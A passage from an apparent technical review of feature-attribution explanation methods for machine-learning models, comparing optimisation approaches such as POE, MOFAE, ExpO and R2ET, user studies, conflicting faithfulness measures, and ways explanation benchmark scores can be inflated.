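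MOFAE found good explanations on some functions but left gaps in its coverage of the front. On the cubic and the exponential it missed the most stable part of the front, and on a cubic with interactions between features some of its explanations were not on the front. Adding complexity as a third property made the gaps worse. This is expected because a front between three properties is a surface, and if 10 explanations cover a curve well, it may take about 100 to cover a surface as well.

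Tadesse and colleagues criticise MOFAE for giving users no control over where its explanations fall on the front. That matters to a user who wants a particular balance or a small adjustment to an existing explanation. A user who doesn't know what balance to ask for may prefer to look at several explanations and pick one. POE can also provide several explanations by solving the problem for a range of weights. When its losses are convex, this is likely to be faster and more reliable than a genetic search.

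On problems with few features, POE took less than 0.01 seconds for each trade-off weight, compared with 33 seconds for AGG and 41 seconds for MOFAE. POE is this fast when it can use a formula or solve a simple convex problem, and slower when it needs a quadratic program. In a test on 10 ImageNet photographs, the other methods' explanations bunched together in one corner of the front, while POE's covered more of it. AGG and MOFAE were again limited by their ingredients.

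### Training a model that is easier to explain

The methods so far take the model as given. ExpO (Explanation-based Optimization) instead changes how the model is trained, so that existing methods such as LIME can explain it better. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, add a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[L(f, x_i, y_i) + \gamma\, R(f, x_i)\bigr].$$

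Here $L$ is the prediction error for an example $x_i$ with the correct answer $y_i$. To calculate the penalty $R$, ExpO samples points near $x_i$, runs the model on them, fits a linear function to the outputs and takes the average squared error of the fit. The penalty is zero if the model is linear near $x_i$. Training therefore favours models that are closer to linear around each example, and the weight $\gamma$ controls how much accuracy can be traded for this.

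Plumb and colleagues trained neural networks with and without the penalty and explained both with LIME. The table shows averages over 20 runs, and lower is better in every column. LIME's error is how badly its linear explanation predicts the model's output near the input, and its instability is the average squared change in the explanation between nearby inputs.

| Dataset | Prediction error, ordinary | Prediction error, ExpO | LIME's error, ordinary | LIME's error, ExpO | LIME's instability, ordinary | LIME's instability, ExpO |
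|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| Communities | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Housing | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.0047 | 0.0012 |
| Music | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.0110 | 0.0023 |
| Red wine quality | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 0.0025 | 0.0013 | 0.00007 |
| Song release year | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.029 | 0.0368 | 0.0017 |

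LIME's explanations became more faithful and more stable on every dataset in the table, and prediction error either fell or barely changed. Faithfulness and stability improve together because a nearly linear model has a nearly constant gradient. On a dataset of hospital patients, ExpO improved the explanations by at least half without affecting accuracy.

These results don't show that models can always be made more explainable without losing accuracy. The datasets are small or have few features, and the curves that ExpO removes may have been mostly noise. If the true relationship bends sharply, as the lending model does at an income of 2, a strong penalty would make the model less accurate near the bend.

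The penalty also adds computation to training. ExpO needs to sample at least as many neighbours as there are features, and the computation for the linear fit grows with the cube of the number of features. A version that needs less computation changes one random feature at a time. It ran twice as fast on the song data, but usually improved the explanations less and slightly reduced accuracy on the hospital data.

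In a user study, 54 participants tried to raise a model's predicted house price by changing one feature at a time, guided by an explanation. They needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the ordinary model. More participants also found the ExpO model's explanations useful than the ordinary model's. The results reflect both the model and its explanations, since a more nearly linear model is easier to steer.

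**Keeping the same top features.** R2ET (Robust Ranking Explanation via Thickness) aims to keep the highest-scoring features the same when the input changes slightly. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, argue that this kind of stability matters because people mostly look at those few features. The distance between two explanations doesn't reliably show whether their top features match. Changing the scores from $(3, 2.9)$ to $(2.9, 3)$ moves them only 0.14 but puts a different feature on top, while changing them to $(5, 2.9)$ moves them by 2 and keeps the order the same.

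R2ET trains the model to have large gaps between the gradients of the top $k$ features and those of the others, and to have low curvature:

$$\min_f\ L(f) - \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\sum_{i \le k}\ \sum_{j > k} (g_i - g_j)\Bigr] + \lambda_2\, \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\|H(x)\|\bigr].$$

The features are ranked by their gradients $g_i$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. If two features' scores differ by 2 and the gap can shrink by at most 4 per unit of distance, an attacker has to move the input by at least 0.5 to swap their ranks. Doubling the gap or halving the curvature doubles that distance.

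Chen and colleagues attacked the explanations by making small changes to the input that left the prediction almost the same. The table shows the percentage of the top $k$ features that stayed in the top $k$ after the attack, with $k = 8$ for the first three datasets and $k = 50$ for the others. "Smooth units" means replacing the network's ReLU units with a smooth version, with no other change to training.

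| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD | BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 | 69.4 |
| Smooth units | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 | 68.7 |
| R2ET | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| R2ET, gaps only | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 | 70.9 |

R2ET helped most on MNIST's digit images and ADHD's graph data. On the three tabular datasets (Adult, Bank and COMPAS), smooth units did better than the full version of R2ET, which on Bank did slightly worse than ordinary training. No version was best on every dataset, so a user would have to test several.

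Chen and colleagues report that R2ET retains the model's accuracy. On BP, another graph dataset, reducing curvature alone kept 75.0% of the top features, more than any version of R2ET, but its AUC, a measure of classification performance, was 4.6% lower than that of one R2ET variant.

The attacks also expose a weakness in stability losses based on distance, such as POE's, because an explanation can look stable by distance even when its most important features are easy to displace. On ADHD, an attack designed to move the explanation as far as possible left 81.1% of the ordinary model's top features in place, but an attack designed to change the ranking left only 45.5%.

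A bank that is still developing its lending model could use ExpO or R2ET and then apply POE to the result, since a model with lower curvature leaves less conflict for POE to manage. An auditor who has to explain the model already in use can't retrain it, because the retrained model may make different decisions for different reasons.

Explanation quality can also guide the choice between models. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein (2025) tune a model's settings for both predictive performance and agreement between attribution methods. Agreement is easy to calculate without a known correct explanation, but methods that share a weakness can agree and still be wrong. For example, SmoothGrad and LIME can give the same scores on the cubic, with the same error.

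## How should a user choose the balance between properties?

A user can put weights on the losses, set a limit on one property while optimising another, or choose from explanations along the Pareto front. Limits are often the easiest to interpret, because the effect of a weight depends on units and on the number of inputs. The best balance depends on the task, but there is little evidence on this. Tadesse and colleagues list a preferred property for each of three tasks, but the user studies they cite clearly support only one of these preferences.

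### Weights, limits and displayed fronts

Weights set how much of one loss a user will accept to reduce another, while a limit caps one loss at a chosen amount. If applicants A and B have income gradients of 0 and 3, a lender might allow their explanations to differ by at most 1. The most faithful explanations within that limit have income scores of 1 and 2. Weights of 2/3 on gradient matching and 1/3 on average difference give the same scores, but the lender would have no obvious reason to pick those weights. When the losses are convex, almost any limit gives the same result as some choice of weights.

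Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, state their preferences as limits:

$$\min_w\ \text{faithfulness loss}(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{property loss}(w) = 0.$$

Setting the limit on the stability loss to zero selects the most faithful explanation that never changes between similar inputs. The same limit doesn't work for complexity, because the paper's complexity loss counts the non-zero scores, so only the all-zero explanation would meet it. The sparse explanations used in the paper had two non-zero scores.

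Limits can also be impossible to meet. If the lender wants identical explanations for A and B and a gradient-matching loss below 4, no explanation qualifies, because identical explanations have a loss of at least 4.5. A weighted sum always has a solution, so a user who doesn't know what is achievable may want to start with weights.

Displaying a front, from MOFAE or from repeated runs of POE, suits a user who can recognise a suitable explanation but can't specify it in advance. With POE, evenly spaced weights may give a poor display. For example, with 100 inputs, a stability weight of 0.1 removes 96% of each gradient's deviation from the average, so the explanations at higher weights look nearly the same. Evenly spaced values of a limit spread the explanations out better.

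Choosing by eye is also risky because people can agree with an explanation that doesn't reflect how the model works (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*). A display should therefore show the losses next to the explanations.

### Why weights can miss part of the front

Each possible explanation can be plotted as a point, with one loss on each axis. Points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Minimising the total means sliding this line towards the origin until it touches only the last achievable points. If the front curves towards the origin, each point on it is the last one for some choice of weights. If the front has a dent, the line always passes the points inside it before reaching a last point on one side or the other, so no choice of weights selects them.

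Convex losses, such as POE's for fixed inputs, rule out dents. If we average the scores of two explanations, a convex loss of the resulting explanation is at most the average of the original two losses. For A and B, the explanation halfway between the gradients and the shared average has losses of 1.125 and 4.5, each half the average of the corresponding losses for those two explanations.

Measuring simplicity by the number of features is not convex and can create a dent in the trade-off curve. Suppose a model scores applicants by income minus spending, $f = x_1 - x_2$, and the perturbations usually move both features together. If the perturbation to each feature has an average square of 1 and the product of the two averages 0.8, the best explanations of each length are as follows.

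| Scores | Features used | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0.40 |
| $(0.2, 0)$ | 1 | 0.36 |
| $(1, -1)$ | 2 | 0 |

The one-feature explanation is on the front because only the all-zero explanation is shorter, and that one is less faithful. But minimising a weighted total never selects the one-feature explanation if faithfulness has any weight. The other two explanations average one feature and an infidelity of 0.20, which is lower than the one-feature explanation's infidelity, so at least one of them has a lower total. A limit of one feature does select the one-feature explanation, but the table shows that a second feature would remove all the remaining infidelity, so the user might then reconsider the limit.

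### How transparent are the weights?

Tadesse and colleagues describe POE's weights as a transparent and intuitive control. This is true of the direction of the effect, because raising one weight and leaving the others alone never increases the loss for that property. The size of the effect is much harder to predict.

When the similarities are equal, the shrinkage factor $\lambda_F/(\lambda_F + 2N\lambda_R)$ is the share of each gradient's deviation that survives. With 100 inputs, equal weights preserve only 1/201 of the deviation, which is far from an even balance. The table shows this share under equal weights for the losses as Tadesse and colleagues define them and for two rescaled versions.

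| Number of inputs | Losses as defined | Divided by number of terms | Divided by largest value on the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 33% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 33% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 33% | 50% |

The main synthetic tests used a grid of a million inputs, with 100 values for each of three features. With the losses as defined for fixed inputs, halving the deviations on this grid requires a stability weight of about 0.0000005. These definitions don't divide each loss by its number of terms, although the proof of Proposition 1 does.

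Dividing each loss by its largest value on the front makes the weights easier still to read. Gradient matching is largest when all the explanations equal the average gradient, and average difference is largest when they equal the gradients themselves. If $c$ is the surviving share, the rescaled total is

$$\lambda_F (1 - c)^2 + \lambda_R\, c^2,$$

which is lowest at $c = \lambda_F/(\lambda_F + \lambda_R)$. When the weights sum to 1, the surviving share is simply the weight on faithfulness, so a weight of 0.7 keeps 70% of each deviation. The exact match holds only for equal similarities. The scale also depends on the data, so one applicant with an extreme gradient can change what a given weight means for everyone else.

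Limits avoid this problem if the user states them per pair. An average squared difference of at most 1 means the same thing for 100 applicants as for 1,000.

The right balance also depends on the units, because the complexity term adds up absolute scores while gradient matching adds up squared differences. With equal weights, POE moves every score 0.5 closer to zero, stopping at zero, so B's gradient of $(3, 1)$ becomes $(2.5, 0.5)$. If the lender measures income in thousands instead of tens of thousands, the same gradient is $(0.3, 1)$ and the explanation becomes $(0, 0.5)$. Income disappears from the explanation, though neither the model nor the applicant has changed. If the lender instead reports credit scores in hundredths of a point, the gradient is $(300, 100)$ and the complexity term has almost no effect.

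Putting all features on a common scale, such as standard deviations, deals with differences in the features' units, and rescaling the output deals with differences in the output's units. A limit on the number of features doesn't depend on the output's units, but which features are kept still depends on how the user scales them.

### Which inputs should have similar explanations?

The stability loss also needs a similarity for every pair of inputs, and this can matter as much as the weights. Suppose a model gives men 3 points per unit of income and women 1 point, and a man and a woman apply with identical finances. With a similarity of 1 and equal weights, POE gives them income scores of 2.2 and 1.8, which shrinks the gap from 2 points to 0.4. With a similarity of 0, the scores stay at 3 and 1. An auditor looking for discrimination needs the explanations produced with a similarity of 0, because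 the smaller gap makes the problem easy to miss.

Tadesse and colleagues advise users to base the similarity measure on domain knowledge and the task. Their default for the inductive setting is a Gaussian kernel, which still requires a length scale. Nofshin and colleagues face a similar choice, because their stability loss measures the largest change in the explanation per unit of distance within a radius. They used radii from 0.1 to 2 for different models. The optimisation can't set the length scale or the radius, because a stability loss can't determine which people the user should regard as alike.

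### Simulated and human users

The POE paper recommends prioritising faithfulness over low complexity for auditing a model, stability over faithfulness for counterfactual reasoning (predicting how the output would change if the input changed), and smoothness over faithfulness for detecting bias. It bases the first two recommendations on the study by Nofshin and colleagues.

They compared four kinds of explanation: faithful, sparse, stable, and both sparse and stable. Each was meant to be as faithful as its other properties allowed. They built some from known formulas for the models and found others by random sampling, so these are less exact than POE's optima.

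The explanations supported three tasks. In the forbidden-feature task, the user decides whether the model used a feature the rules prohibit. In the counterfactual task, the user says whether the output will rise or fall when one feature changes. In forward simulation, the user predicts the model's output.

Before recruiting anyone, Nofshin and colleagues ran the tasks on simulated users, each a small decision tree trained on 10 examples and tested on 500. One type of user could multiply every score by its input and add up the results, while the other used only the two highest scores, to imitate limited attention. Three tasks, three models and two types of user made 18 conditions. Ten of these showed differences between explanations, and they chose four to test on people.

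Of 287 people recruited online, 156 passed the comprehension checks. Participants made decisions about the health of imaginary aliens, guided by scores from an "alien researcher", so they had no prior knowledge to rely on. Each saw one kind of explanation, studied 10 examples with answers, and answered 30 test questions. The median group size was 10.

| Task | Best for simulated users | All participants | Top half of each group |
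|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden feature | Faithful | Faithful beat all others | Faithful beat all others |
| Counterfactual | Stable | Stable beat sparse, but not faithful | Stable beat all others |
| Forward simulation | Faithful and sparse | Faithful beat sparse-and-stable | Faithful beat both stable kinds |
| Forward simulation, time pressure | Sparse | No significant differences | Sparse beat faithful |

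The simulation predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Seven held when all participants were included and 13 when only the top-scoring half were, and no significant difference went the opposite way. In one condition, some participants got nearly all 30 questions right while others scored around 15, the score expected from guessing. Nofshin and colleagues therefore looked separately at the people who had worked out how to use the explanations. This is reasonable as exploration, but it leaves about five people per group. Selecting people by their scores also removes much of the overlap between groups, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

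The result on forbidden features supports the recommendation for auditing, though the design of the task almost guaranteed it. The model used many features, some of them only slightly, and the sparse explanations kept only the two with the highest scores. An explanation that drops the forbidden feature can't show that the model used it. One participant noticed that the sparse explanation gave the forbidden feature a score of 0 even when the correct answer was that the doctor had used it. A short explanation that always included the forbidden feature would also have shown whether the model used it. An auditor needs the explanation to be accurate about that feature, and a single weight on overall complexity can't specify that.

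### Stable explanations and large changes

The recommendation for counterfactual reasoning has weaker support, because stable explanations beat faithful ones only among the top performers. The model in this task also favoured them. Each feature $x_d$ contributed a straight trend and a fast ripple:

$$w_d x_d + 5\sin(20 x_d).$$

For a feature with a trend of 20 points per unit, the ripple makes the gradient vary between −80 and 120. In a sample question, such a feature falls by 15, so the trend lowers the output by 300. The ripple can change the output by at most 10, so the trend determines the answer. The stable explanation showed the trend, while the faithful one described the ripple near the input.

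Nofshin and colleagues measured faithfulness within about 0.05 of the input, where the faithful explanation had a loss of 3.26 and the stable one had a loss of 23.69. If they had measured infidelity for changes of 15, the stable explanation would have been more faithful. The experiment therefore shows that people need an explanation that is accurate for changes of the size they are asked about. A user who needs this should first choose a faithfulness loss that uses perturbations of that size. They may then have little reason to give up faithfulness for stability.

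Part of the advantage of stable explanations may also have come from people ignoring them. Several participants who were given stable explanations worked out good rules directly from the examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changes is easier to ignore, which leaves people more attention for the inputs. They had no group without explanations, so they couldn't test whether people would have done just as well in that case.

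### When image explanations help people

Tadesse and colleagues base their recommendation about smoothness on a study by Colin and colleagues, who asked 1,150 people online to learn how image classifiers behave. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, explanations. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images without explanations. One comparison group saw no explanations, and another saw maps of visually striking regions that did not depend on the model.

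The first scenario used a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. The second used a model that distinguished two families of leaves, and the third used an ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the final session.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
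| Unrelated to the model | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Over all three sessions, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the biased husky classifier. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows where to look but not which feature the model detects there. If both species have ears in the same place, highlighting the ears doesn't show which ear shape the model associates with a kit fox.

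This study doesn't establish that smoothness matters more than faithfulness for detecting bias, because Colin and colleagues compared whole methods, which differ in much more than smoothness, and never varied smoothness alone. They suggest that coarse maps suit coarse cues. A snowy background fills a large area, which Grad-CAM shows as one patch and the plain gradient shows as scattered dots. The leaf model relied on veins and edges, where fine maps did well. A bias that depends on a small detail, such as a watermark, might therefore call for a less smooth explanation.

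Their other measurements are compatible with a benefit from simplicity. On the husky task, the maps that compressed into the smallest image files were the most useful, and smooth maps usually compress well. For the leaves, the relationship between file size and usefulness was inconclusive. Standard faithfulness scores predicted usefulness poorly, but this doesn't show that making a given map smoother but less faithful would help anyone.

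### What people say they want

Asking people about their preferences takes less work than testing them. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 people with investment experience to rate 12 criteria from 1 to 5 for different uses of an explanation. The table gives the experts' average ratings for the three criteria closest to POE's losses.

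| Use | Faithfulness | Stability | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the model | 4.61 | 4.27 | 3.42 |
| Assessing what it can do | 4.09 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Supporting a decision | 4.14 | 3.83 | 3.31 |
| Adjusting how it uses data | 4.26 | 4.00 | 3.31 |
| Learning about the subject | 4.20 | 4.17 | 3.60 |
| Auditing | 4.54 | 3.83 | 3.03 |

These ratings agree with the recommendation to put faithfulness before low complexity in an audit. The investors favoured faithfulness even more strongly, rating it 4.78 against 2.62 for compactness. For learning about the subject, they rated stability highest, at 4.38. Overall, they rated compactness lower than the experts did, at 2.98 against 3.45, although Tadesse and colleagues suggest that people without AI expertise may prefer shorter explanations. The investors did value explanations that are easy to understand, but these need not be short.

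Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights when scoring explanation methods, but the ratings are too close together to work well as weights in POE. If each loss is divided by its largest value on the front, weighting by the experts' ratings for faithfulness and stability would keep 54% of each gradient's deviation for an audit and 50% for learning about the subject. The resulting explanations would be almost the same, although the two uses are very different. Both groups also gave high ratings to two criteria that POE has no loss for: whether an explanation conveys the model's uncertainty and whether it states its limitations.

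### How much faithfulness do readers notice?

More recently, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied faithfulness directly. The experiment showed 200 people graphs of artificial time series, with a highlighted region that supposedly determined a simulated AI's classification. The highlight overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice questions with feedback, participants predicted the AI's classification of 20 new graphs.

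Participants were less accurate when explanations were 70% correct than when they were 100% correct, but no less accurate at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. If readers tolerate small errors but stop following the explanation beyond some point, a limit on unfaithfulness suits them better than a fixed trade-off between faithfulness and other properties. The experiment doesn't locate that point, and it measured correctness by overlap with a known region, which isn't the same as gradient matching. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants performed well above chance.

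An explanation can help for reasons unrelated to its properties. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people used an AI's help to judge whether a text was deceptive. LIME heat maps improved their decisions, but so did heat maps that highlighted words at random. A user who tests a new balance of properties should therefore compare it with both a random explanation and no explanation.

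How people read the scores also matters. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's decisions from tables of five features. When the explanation showed how strongly each feature counted for or against a decision, all the students added up the bars, concentrating on the longest. When it showed importance without direction, they used three strategies, and some gave up on the explanation.

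Adding the bars works for SHAP scores because each score is an amount of output. It doesn't work for gradients, which a reader would first have to multiply by the inputs. Only 15 of the 156 participants in the alien study described doing that. If readers are likely to add the bars, a POE user can do the multiplication in advance and put some weight on function matching, so that the bars add up to roughly the model's output.

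## Does a better score mean a better explanation?

A better score means a better explanation only if the loss measures something the reader needs to know. Direct optimisation can't guarantee this, because it minimises whatever loss it is given. Common measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and researchers have raised standard scores without making explanations any more informative. The same objection applies to methods such as SmoothGrad and LIME, which also minimise losses, though theirs are harder to see and change.

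### Perfect scores that mislead

Under gradient matching, the plain gradient gets a perfect score by definition, even where it misleads. In the earlier lending model, the gradient for an applicant with an income of 1.99 is $(0, 1)$, which gives income no weight. Its loss is zero, yet one more unit of income would add 2.97 points.

Function matching has the opposite weakness, which is that too many explanations are perfect. For the input $(1, 2)$ and the output 5, it requires only that

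$$w_1 + 2w_2 = 5.$$

The scores $(5, 0)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(0, 2.5)$ all have zero loss, although $(5, 0)$ gives all the credit to the first feature and $(0, 2.5)$ gives it all to the second. The scores $(-5, 5)$ also have zero loss, and they make the first feature count against the output.

Optimising for another property as well may select the wrong explanation. Suppose the model is $f = 5x_1$, which ignores the second feature. Among the perfect explanations, $(0, 2.5)$ has the smallest total score, so a user who adds a small complexity term gets an explanation that credits only the feature the model doesn't use. Requiring the same scores to work for several inputs helps in this case, because only $(5, 0)$ also reproduces the output of 10 at $(2, 2)$.

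The main reply to this objection is that anyone can inspect an explicit loss and replace it. The failure above is visible from the formula, and replacing the complexity term with gradient matching, at any positive weight, gives $(5, 0)$. A LIME user would first have to work out the loss from the sampling scheme and the distance weights. But someone still has to check the loss, and an applicant cannot do that from the scores alone.

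### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

Replacing one loss with another requires a reason to prefer the new one, and the available measures conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which three measures each favour a different explanation. A model gives 20 points to an input with four features, all switched on. Switching off a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points, depending on the feature. Infidelity uses these single-feature changes, while sufficiency keeps the two top-ranked features and comprehensiveness removes them.

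| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(12, 3, 2, 1)$ | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| $(2, 4, 3, 1)$ | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| $(2, 1, 4, 3)$ | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The scores $(12, 3, 2, 1)$ predict every single-feature change exactly, so they have lower infidelity than $(2, 4, 3, 1)$. But $(2, 4, 3, 1)$ does better on sufficiency, because its top two features, 2 and 3, keep 7 of the 20 points by themselves, while the other scores' top two, features 1 and 2, keep only 1. Feature 1 has a large effect when the other three are on, but adds almost nothing to feature 2 alone. Without such interactions, the scores with the lowest infidelity would also have done best on the other two measures. Shanklin and colleagues built the model to produce these reversals,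 so the example shows that they are possible but not how common they are.

Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to three choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which changes in output count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published measures in these terms. A reader can take a list of scores as a prediction of what each change would do, as a ranking, or as a selection of important features, and each interpretation needs a different test. Shanklin and colleagues therefore advise people to justify their choice of measure by the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purpose it serves, rather than look for one correct measure.

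They apply this advice to credit denials. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in the model's output among factors using Shapley values, and reports the factors with the largest shares. Their example uses a strong reference profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the lender rejected the application instead of approving it, and because applicants need to know where they fell short.

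They find no equally clear answer for factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the model's measure of default risk, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice limited to two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the measure by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the entry for credit use is a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

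Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail in another. If two factors are both bad, and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would get any credit.

Someone who optimises explanations directly can combine several measures in one loss, but then has to justify their weights as well. Checking the result on measures the optimiser didn't use, as Decker and colleagues did for AGG, is a partial safeguard. This check is most useful when these measures test the same interpretation of the scores in a different way. If they test another interpretation, a poor result may mean only that the explanation serves a different purpose.

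### Higher scores without better explanations

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues showed this for explanations that highlight words in a text (*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, 2023). They greatly increased comprehensiveness scores while leaving the model's predictions and explanations on ordinary texts essentially unchanged.

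Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed, so calculating it means running the model on incomplete texts. Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to recognise whether a text is complete, contains only the highlighted words, or lacks them. They then wrapped the original model in a program that uses this detector to choose its output. The program returns the original prediction for a complete text, zero confidence in the predicted class if the highlighted words are missing, and full confidence if only those words are present.

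For example, a model might be 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words. The comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3. The wrapper replaces the 40% with zero, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest value possible for that review. The table shows the average results for film reviews.

| Method that chose the highlighted words | Comprehensiveness, original model | Comprehensiveness, wrapped model |
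|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, well above LIME's 0.38 without it. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average, because the original model was already 85.8% confident when it received the highlighted words alone.

This method requires control over the model, so it doesn't show that optimising a fixed model's explanations makes them uninformative. It matters most to an auditor who receives a model and its scores from a developer with an interest in the result. But a search that changes only the explanation can also exploit the model's odd behaviour on altered inputs. Fong and Vedaldi found this when their masks produced patterns that fooled the network.

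Scores can also be inflated unintentionally. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines methods that train two networks together. A selector receives the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor predicts the class from those features alone. Training rewards correct predictions and penalises or limits the number of features. The selector can therefore learn to classify the input and encode the answer in its choice of features. With ten digits, for instance, it could use a different pixel position to signal each digit.

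One of these methods, L2X, identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single selected pixel. To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on images with a random half of the pixels hidden. EVAL-X is trained separately from the selector, so it can't learn the code. Its accuracy on L2X's selected pixels was 11.4%, close to guessing.

Jethani and colleagues also introduced REAL-X, which trains its predictor on randomly masked inputs, as EVAL-X does. REAL-X achieved 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X. The shared training procedure may favour REAL-X in this comparison, but two radiologists also preferred its selections on 50 chest X-rays, giving it an average rank of 1.08 among four methods, against 3.57 for L2X. However, they judged whether the selected areas were enough for a diagnosis, not whether the model relied on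 them.

Tasks with known answers provide a clearer test. Jethani and colleagues used three established artificial datasets in which the sign of one feature decides which other features determine the label, so a correct explanation always includes that feature. REAL-X selected it every time. On the first dataset, INVASE, another jointly trained method, scored higher than REAL-X on predictive accuracy, at 71.3% against 70.1%, but selected this feature only 41% of the time. However, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected on that dataset were irrelevant, against 1.3% for INVASE.

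POE avoids this kind of code because its losses compare the scores with the gradient or output of a fixed model, and no second network is trained to interpret the scores. It is still useful to test any loss on cases where the correct explanation is known. When Zhou and Shah inserted revealing words into film reviews, their optimised search found more of those words than LIME in one setting and fewer in another.

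EVAL-X has its own weakness, because it can't test whether the model used the words that an explanation highlights. Hsia and colleagues took the model's predicted label for each film review and highlighted the words in the review most typical of that label, using no other information from the model. EVAL-X had an accuracy of 83.7% with 10 highlighted words and 92.4% with 100, almost equal to the original model's 92.5%. Hsia and colleagues conclude that EVAL-X fails to detect explanations that encode the prediction. Another interpretation is that these words are real evidence for the label and should score highly, whether or not the model used them.

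### Inputs unlike the training data

Measures that remove features depend on the model's output for inputs that may never occur in practice. A tenth of the words from a film review, for example, don't form a normal review. Training does little to determine the output for such a fragment, so a fall in confidence may mean that important evidence is missing or only that the input is strange. Texts with missing words are easy to distinguish from complete ones. Hsia and colleagues' detector, which had to choose between five kinds of text, was right for 85% to 94% of the film-review inputs, depending on the explanation method.

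For example, suppose every real applicant to the lending model has an income of at least 0.5, and the model gives 15 points to anyone with no income, either by design or through an accident of training. This rule doesn't affect any real decision. Applicant B has 5 points. Without this rule, removing income lowers B's score by 3. With it, removing income raises the score by 10, so an explanation based on removal would present income as counting against B.

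Existing remedies change the model or need control over its training. ROAR, a test by Hooker and colleagues, removes the top-ranked features from the training data as well as the test data and retrains the model, so that it has trained on altered inputs. But the retrained model isn't the one the explanation describes. Jethani and colleagues add that it can learn to decode any information hidden in the choice of features. Hase and colleagues suggest adding randomly masked copies of the inputs to the original training data, which an outside auditor can't do.

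Gradient matching and function matching avoid this problem when they use only the gradient and the output at real inputs. But gradient matching covers only tiny changes to the input. Infidelity allows a compromise, because the user can choose perturbations that keep the input realistic, such as replacing B's income with that of a similar applicant.

### Faithful scores and users' questions

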